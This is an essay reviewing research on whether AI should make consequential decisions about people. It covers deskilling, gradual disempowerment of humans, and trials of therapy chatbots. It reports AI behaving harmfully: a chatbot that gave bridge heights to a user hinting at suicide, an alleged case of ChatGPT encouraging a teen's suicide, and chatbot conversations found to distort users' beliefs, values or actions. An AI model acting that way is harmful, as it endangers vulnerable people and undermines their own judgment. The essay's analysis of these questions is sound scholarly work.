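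During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent better than students with only their books, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent better. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had only their books, a difference that would lower a class average of 60 points to about 50. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had only their books.

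The students with the plain chatbot often asked for the answer, and they didn't think they had learned any less. A teacher who saw only their practice work would have thought they were doing well. The tutoring version's safeguards prevented most of the harm, which is useful to schools that can control what software their students use. But even the tutoring version's large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

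The experiment is strong evidence that unrestricted help can keep students from learning something. But it covered only four lessons at one school, with the exam soon after the practice, so it provides little evidence about years of use or whether people lose abilities they already have. Mowshowitz reports on several decades of teaching mathematics to computer science students in a course whose content hardly changed. Test scores fell, and the share of students handing in homework dropped from about 70 to 35 percent. He blames the habit of looking things up online, but one teacher's records can't separate the effect of that habit from the effects of other changes at his university.

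Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts part of the objection that students may not need to solve problems alone if they will always have a program that can. Most people no longer need logarithm tables, and many school exercises may become equally pointless. Yao is concerned about the exercises that also taught students what counts as a good reason or when to distrust a result. Mrs Alder's assessor loses nothing important if she forgets how to add up the points, but if she never has to form her own view of how many hours a woman needs, she may stop noticing when the total is absurd.

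Yao calls the larger danger "capacity dissolution", in which the work still looks fine but nobody involved can explain, challenge or repair it. The argument would apply even to a program that never made a mistake, because someone must still decide what the program is for. Yao argues about what people ought to be able to do, but does not measure whether they are losing that ability. A school could start to measure this by asking students to defend their essays aloud, since a good essay no longer shows that the student understood it.

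### The people decided about

Most research on human oversight concerns the official or doctor who uses the program. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) considers the person the decision affects. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for choices that transform a person's life, can't be undone and close off other lives the person might have had. Ji argues that AI can leave people feeling they have made such a choice when a system has already determined which futures look realistic. They may end up in one of these futures by accepting a series of recommendations, without comparing it with the alternatives.

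Mrs Alder might receive a letter offering 7 hours of care at home or a place in a nursing home. She can choose freely between them, but if 14 hours would have let her stay safely at home for years, the formula has already removed the option she would have wanted. An explanation of how she could have scored higher would come too late to help her decide how she wants to live, because the agency has defined what a good result is.

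Ji wants systems to indicate what they can't predict, account for how much help each user has, and give people a way to recover when a recommended path fails. These demands are sensible, particularly for people for whom a mistake would be serious. But Ji presents no data showing that AI weakens people's ability to choose. The main example is a security guard in China whose chatbot invented a publishing contract for his poems, and ordinary deception explains that case well enough.

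People seldom appeal when an insurer refuses to approve care. Private Medicare insurers refused advance approval 3.2 million times in 2023, according to KFF, a health research organization. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of those, or about 306,000. More than 2.8 million refusals went uncontested, and some of the patients affected probably gave up care they were entitled to.

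The figures show that a right to appeal protects only a small minority unless an agency makes appealing easy. They aren't evidence that computers made people less willing to appeal, because KFF's count doesn't separate out refusals that involved software, and people have always left many official decisions unchallenged.

Citizens have even less influence over how agencies design these systems. In the 1970s, many observers expected computers to let ordinary people debate policy directly with officials. Mowshowitz writes that governments instead built websites with information about services, and that the idea of direct participation "has quietly faded away". Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients objected to Smart Check but did not stop the pilot.

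### Officials who approve what they can't check

An institution could lose the ability to judge while its leaders keep signing decisions. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this to Chinese emperors, who had the final say but depended on others to tell them what was happening. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers and became powerful because they could choose which reports the emperor saw first. Niu thinks software that ranks documents and drafts decisions could gain the same kind of influence, even though officials would keep their formal authority.

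*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) offers a theory of how this could happen even if everyone is competent. Doubts and conditions disappear as a report passes from one stage to the next. Mrs Alder's assessor might write that the daughter can help "for now, if her back holds up". A program summarizes this as "family support available", a manager counts the case among those with low needs, and the director approves a budget based on that count. No one lied to the director, but she doesn't know that the daughter may have to stop helping.

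Hill has not tested this theory, but Niu ran a small test using records from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration hides failures, countries should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as their online services improve. A 0.1 increase in a country's score on a 0-to-1 UN index of online services was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there that year.

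This result is weak evidence. It rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, although a second analysis that could use only six of the countries was. Better-run governments may also have had fewer failures to report. Niu acknowledges that the test can't measure the underlying risk.

Niu also blames the software too much in discussing Robodebt, writing that the automated system kept the Cabinet from seeing what the policy did to people. Officials left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, and they could have done that without an automated system.

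Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a much broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve those interests, and people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Losing influence over the economy could also weaken people's influence over government, for example if companies that no longer need workers used their wealth to change the law.

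This loss is presented as a forecast, not a measurement. Officials who can refuse to carry out a bad policy plausibly give the public some protection, and an agency without them may be more dangerous. But Robodebt's victims had very little economic power and still used the courts to force the government to repay them. Laws and elections can protect people whose work nobody needs, even if slowly.

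*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and outside colleagues, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their values with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. If Mrs Alder's daughter asked Claude whether a good daughter would put her mother in a nursing home and simply adopted the answer, she would be letting it make a moral judgment for her.

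The researchers found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, a severe risk to people's value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and to their actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder risks were much more common. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its chatbot only to please people could make the problem worse.

Even the rarest of these would affect many people, because so many use chatbots. But the study measured the potential for harm within single conversations and did not follow people to see whether they became worse at deciding for themselves. It also concerned people who had chosen to ask for advice, not people about whom an agency's software makes decisions.

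### People who gain a choice

Tools have always made some skills unnecessary, and few people would give up maps to get better at navigating by the stars. A person who had little say in decisions before may gain more from a program than she loses. This is easy to overlook in studies of experienced doctors, because they already had the skill and the authority to use it.

In 2024 Johanna Habicht and colleagues studied a chatbot that helps people in England refer themselves for talking therapy on the National Health Service. It asks about their symptoms and passes the answers to the clinic, where a human therapist treats the patients. Referrals rose by 15 percent at services that introduced the chatbot, compared with 6 percent at similar services without it. At the services with the chatbot, referrals of people from ethnic minorities rose by 29 percent. Patients' comments suggested that some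 found it easier to ask a machine for help because it wouldn't judge them.

The study was not randomized, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the chatbot. It also measured how many people asked for therapy rather than how many recovered. Still, it is good evidence that a program can help people ask for therapy when they had not been doing so. Weizenbaum might have had less objection to this use of a computer, since it brought more patients to human therapists.

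A randomized World Bank study by Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for pupils in Nigeria. Teenagers who spent six weeks in an after-school program, using a chatbot with guidance from teachers, did better on a test than those who had not attended. The gain was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is large for such a short program. Some of it probably came from the extra lessons, because the other pupils got none. But the teenagers took the test with pen and paper, so they had learned something they could use without the chatbot.

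These programs helped people do something they wanted to do, either under a teacher's guidance or before they saw a therapist. Mrs Alder's daughter could get similar help from a chatbot that explains the agency's rules and drafts an appeal for her to check. She would then be better able to contest the 7 hours, but only if the assessor who reads the appeal can still recognize a good argument and has the authority to act on it. The agency's director could keep her assessors in practice by having them decide one case in ten before they see the formula's result.

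## Would a correct decision by a machine still be wrong?

Suppose Mrs Alder's agency has a program that decides as accurately as its best assessor. Each result comes with a truthful explanation, a supervisor hears appeals, and the director is accountable for mistakes. The program gives Mrs Alder 7 hours of care, which is the right number. Most of the complaints people brought against the systems in Idaho, Michigan and Australia would not apply. If Mrs Alder still has a complaint, it is that a machine judged her, and improving the software would not resolve it.

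Nobody has built such a program, and it would be hard to prove that 7 was right. But imagining one lets us separate the objections that depend on mistakes from those that don't.

### Understanding what a decision means

If Mrs Alder gets only 7 hours, her daughter will have to bathe her on most days, which Mrs Alder finds humiliating. A human assessor knows what humiliation is like. She may still grant only 7 hours because other people need the rest more, but she will have understood what she is asking Mrs Alder to put up with. On one view, this understanding is part of treating someone with respect. A language model has never had any privacy, though it could write a sympathetic sentence about losing it.

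*Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) argues that the relationship between doctor and patient matters in itself, because patients are vulnerable and doctors have power over them. Hatherley expects machine learning to damage trust and empathy between them, and doesn't think greater accuracy alone would prevent this. The cardiologist Eric Topol expects the opposite, because software could free doctors from paperwork and give them more time to talk with patients. The outcome may depend on whether hospitals use the saved time for longer appointments or for more patients.

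But if Mrs Alder can't tell from her letter whether a person or a program decided, her loss can't consist of how she feels. A defender of the respect argument can reply that people sometimes lose things without noticing, like a man whose friends secretly despise him. The reply is coherent, but it makes the loss hard to weigh against anything else. If an assessor couldn't visit for three months and the program could answer today, many frail people would reasonably choose the program.

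Human decisions are often impersonal too. If the reports about Cigna are right, its doctors signed refusals too quickly to understand what any refusal meant to the patient. Supporters of automation sometimes conclude that patients would lose nothing if a program took over. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject this kind of inference because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. They are right that officials can still owe people attention even when they fail to give it. But these failures show that a law requiring a human decision can't guarantee respect.

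### Trading places with the judge

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that people are needed to catch machines' mistakes to weaken as technology improves. They instead defend human judgment on the basis of equality between citizens. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should also be subject to such decisions, so that the judge and the judged could in some meaningful sense trade places, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. By this reasoning, a machine that cannot be a defendant should not be a judge, even if its decisions are correct.

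Unlike the program, Mrs Alder's assessor will probably be old one day and may need help with her stockings. That would be true even if the program made better decisions, so the argument doesn't depend on accuracy.

The weakness of role-reversibility as a test is that many human judges are very unlikely to trade places with the people they judge. A wealthy judge who hears eviction cases could in theory lose her house. If that remote possibility is enough, the test is very easy for her to pass. If it isn't, many human decisions fail the test too.

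Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For instance, a human judge who could never be a defendant might become careless or cruel. A program has no comfort or career to protect, so it may not need the same restraint, but the people who choose the program do. The ministers and senior officials behind Robodebt were unlikely to receive one of its debt notices. Role-reversibility may therefore be more useful as a test of who writes the rules and buys the software than of who or what applies the rules.

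In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle because it has to come from someone who is free to refuse it. If a court programmed a computer to shorten the sentences of defendants with sick children, every such defendant could claim the reduction.

The possibility of mercy is a good reason to keep human judges in criminal sentencing, because a judge can be merciful to one defendant without lengthening another's sentence. It is a weaker reason to keep human assessors in home care, where any hours of care an assessor adds out of pity may have to be taken from someone else.

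### Moral facts and their weight

Weizenbaum thought a computer's intelligence would remain alien to human affairs. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, gives a more specific reason not to let computers make some decisions. She thinks a computer might one day "know" that torture is wrong, but only superficially, because it has never felt pain. It would not grasp the weight of moral reasons, so it could not be a moral agent, someone others can properly resent or thank.

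Requiring a decision-maker to have felt pain is too strict. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they can still understand that torture is wrong. Alrawashdeh could answer that these people are conscious and know fear and grief. She also accepts that a computer with consciousness and feelings would be different, so her objection applies only to computers without them.

Alrawashdeh applies the objection to what she calls original decisions, which set rules or aims. Derivative decisions only carry them out. A university makes an original decision when it sets its admissions criteria, and a tutor makes a derivative one when he picks the applicants who best fit those criteria. Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions if a person takes responsibility for the underlying rule.

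This resembles Moor's limit on letting computers choose basic values. Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative because judges apply laws that other people wrote, so her argument could allow the computer judges that Weizenbaum wanted to rule out. She admits that the line between derivative decisions and others is blurry. For example, Mrs Alder's assessor is applying a rule and partly making one when she decides whether difficulty with stockings counts as needing help.

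Alrawashdeh also argues that a computer can harm people but can't wrong them, so the people it harms lose the chance to face someone and say "you have wronged me". This matters less when the decision is correct, because Mrs Alder has then suffered no injustice. If the decision is wrong, she can still resent the agency for relying on a bad program.

### Huq's alternative to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) looked for a general justification for such a right and didn't find one. He points out that people design every program, choose its data and set its goals. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person also considers the case after the program has classified it.

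Huq doubts that being judged by a human would always be more dignified. An applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or simply dislikes her, and some people would prefer a program for that reason. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is partly a matter of taste, which later generations may not share. He also considers mercy a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. An individual defendant is indeed not entitled to mercy, but citizens can still want courts where someone has the power to show it.

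Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. Such a right would have helped people in Idaho far more than having an official sign the faulty budgets. He makes an important exception for decisions that involve moral judgment, which he thinks machines should not make.

This exception could be very large. Huq treats bail as suitable for prediction, and a program can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court. But someone must also decide how great a risk justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted. Machines can still decide bail if officials can set that cut-off in advance. But if a judge has to make that judgment separately for each defendant, bail is unsuitable for machines, and Huq's position is much closer to that of the people he criticizes.

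In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) also considers reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity. He concludes that the right "has failed on all counts" and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. These are strong arguments against a general right, but they leave room for a narrower claim that people are owed human attention when that attention is itself part of what they need.

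### The Therabot trial

That claim is most plausible in psychotherapy, because people go to a therapist partly so that someone will listen. When Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued about machine therapy in 1976, they had almost no evidence. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published what the college calls the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to a chatbot called Therabot. For four weeks, these people received daily prompts to use it, and for another four they could continue without prompts. The other 104 stayed on a waiting list.

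National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average fall in depression scores, on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent among users of the chatbot Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved, so access to Therabot accounts for a little less than half of the reduction at eight weeks. Therabot users also improved more than the waiting list on anxiety and worries about weight, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which is a large effect.

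Staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a program under close supervision. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no program of this kind was ready to work alone in mental health. The trial also compared people using Therabot with people on a waiting list, not with people seeing a therapist, and participants knew which group they were in.

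Other results are less impressive. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies of depression, and an average effect close to zero across eight studies of anxiety.

A Swedish trial came closer to comparing a program with a therapist. The Singapore newspaper Zaobao's *研究：AI缓解社交焦虑效果接近治疗师* reports that 263 adults with social anxiety took a nine-week online course. Each week, either a therapist or an AI program commented on their exercises, and a psychologist checked the AI's comments before participants received them. The researchers misled some participants about who had written the comments. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that people expected more from a human but improved almost as much with AI. Most could not reliably tell which had written their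 comments.

Everyone worked through the same course, so the comments may have mattered less than the exercises. The researchers plan a larger trial and don't claim that AI can replace psychologists.

### What the trials settle between McCarthy and Weizenbaum

McCarthy asked what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people, and wanted it tested. Therabot's results support him on the practical question. A supervised program can probably relieve some people's depression, at least for eight weeks, and this matters a great deal where therapists are scarce.

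The trial also weakens the case for Weizenbaum's fear that patients would feel like mere objects. Users rated their trust and cooperation with Therabot about as highly as patients rate it with human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, was surprised that people treated the program almost like a friend. But Weizenbaum had seen ELIZA's users become attached to a program that understood nothing, so he would not have taken the feelings of Therabot's users as proof that it understood them. Symptom questionnaires also can't measure whether a client has lost something by confiding in a program that can't care about her.

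*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers scored a chatbot on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot expressed empathy very well but struggled to adapt its techniques to the individual, which is nearly the reverse of what most people would expect from a machine. If a program can express empathy this well, then expressing empathy is weak evidence of feeling it.

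Therabot's users had also chosen to use it and could stop whenever they liked, unlike someone whom a program commits to a psychiatric hospital.

### Illinois and Utah

Outside trials, supervision is often missing. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that most reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. In a test described in Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, Nick Haber's team at Stanford University told a mental-health chatbot they had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York. It expressed sympathy, then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

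Illinois restricted AI therapy the same month. Licensed therapists there may use AI for scheduling and, with safeguards, for notes. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself, and companies may not offer therapy by AI alone. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

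Legislators justified the law mainly as protection from unqualified treatment, a concern that better programs could remove. But the law makes no exception for a program that has done well in a trial, so in practice it works like Weizenbaum's ban. It would apparently rule out Therabot as Dartmouth tested it, since staff read its replies only afterward. The law also doesn't stop anyone from confiding in a general chatbot. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of people who reported a mental disorder had turned to one. A law that allowed supervised programs and required evidence of safety might protect these people better.

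Utah has been more permissive with a different task, renewing prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a program from the company Doctronic does this for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Under the announced plan, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the program works alone.

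A program that renews prescriptions can hurt someone if it makes a mistake, so the state needs good evidence that it is accurate. But a woman who has taken the same blood-pressure pill for ten years mostly wants the right pill promptly, and if she gets it, it is hard to say what else she was owed.

### Whether people mind

People seem to make a similar distinction. In experiments published in 2018, Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge decisions made by managers and by algorithms. Participants thought the two were about equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules, but that algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating people.

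Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported in 2022 that people reacted less warmly when an algorithm accepted their application than when a person did. Who decided made less difference when the application was rejected. This may be because people take a person's approval as a compliment but can find reasons to dismiss a rejection from anyone.

People tend to see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference Lat calls the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in 2022 that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a ruling people could understand. Much of the gap seemed to come from doubts about how accurate and thorough the AI was. Those doubts are reasonable for existing systems, but they are not objections to a program that decides correctly.

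People can judge the same message differently if they believe a machine wrote it. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people read identical messages from a therapist to an imaginary client. Those who believed a chatbot had written the messages found them more judgmental. Some explained that a chatbot's sympathy seems empty because it has never felt lonely. Jacobson had suggested that Therabot's users were comfortable because a program wouldn't judge them, but those users were getting help themselves, while the people in the experiment were reading somebody else's conversation.

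These reactions don't settle whether a correct machine decision wrongs anyone. People can resent a decision even when they were treated properly, or be content when they weren't, as ELIZA's users may have been. Attitudes also change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually demand decisions by AI.

Preferences still deserve some weight, because people are less likely to obey a court they distrust. But following them can leave some people worse off. Huq recounts that Flint, Michigan, had a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped the program and had people make the decisions again, and they found far fewer defective pipes. Residents who had been happy with the program probably waited longer for safe pipes. Mrs Alder's agency could avoid imposing one group's preference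 on everyone by letting her choose between the program's answer today and an assessor's visit in three months.
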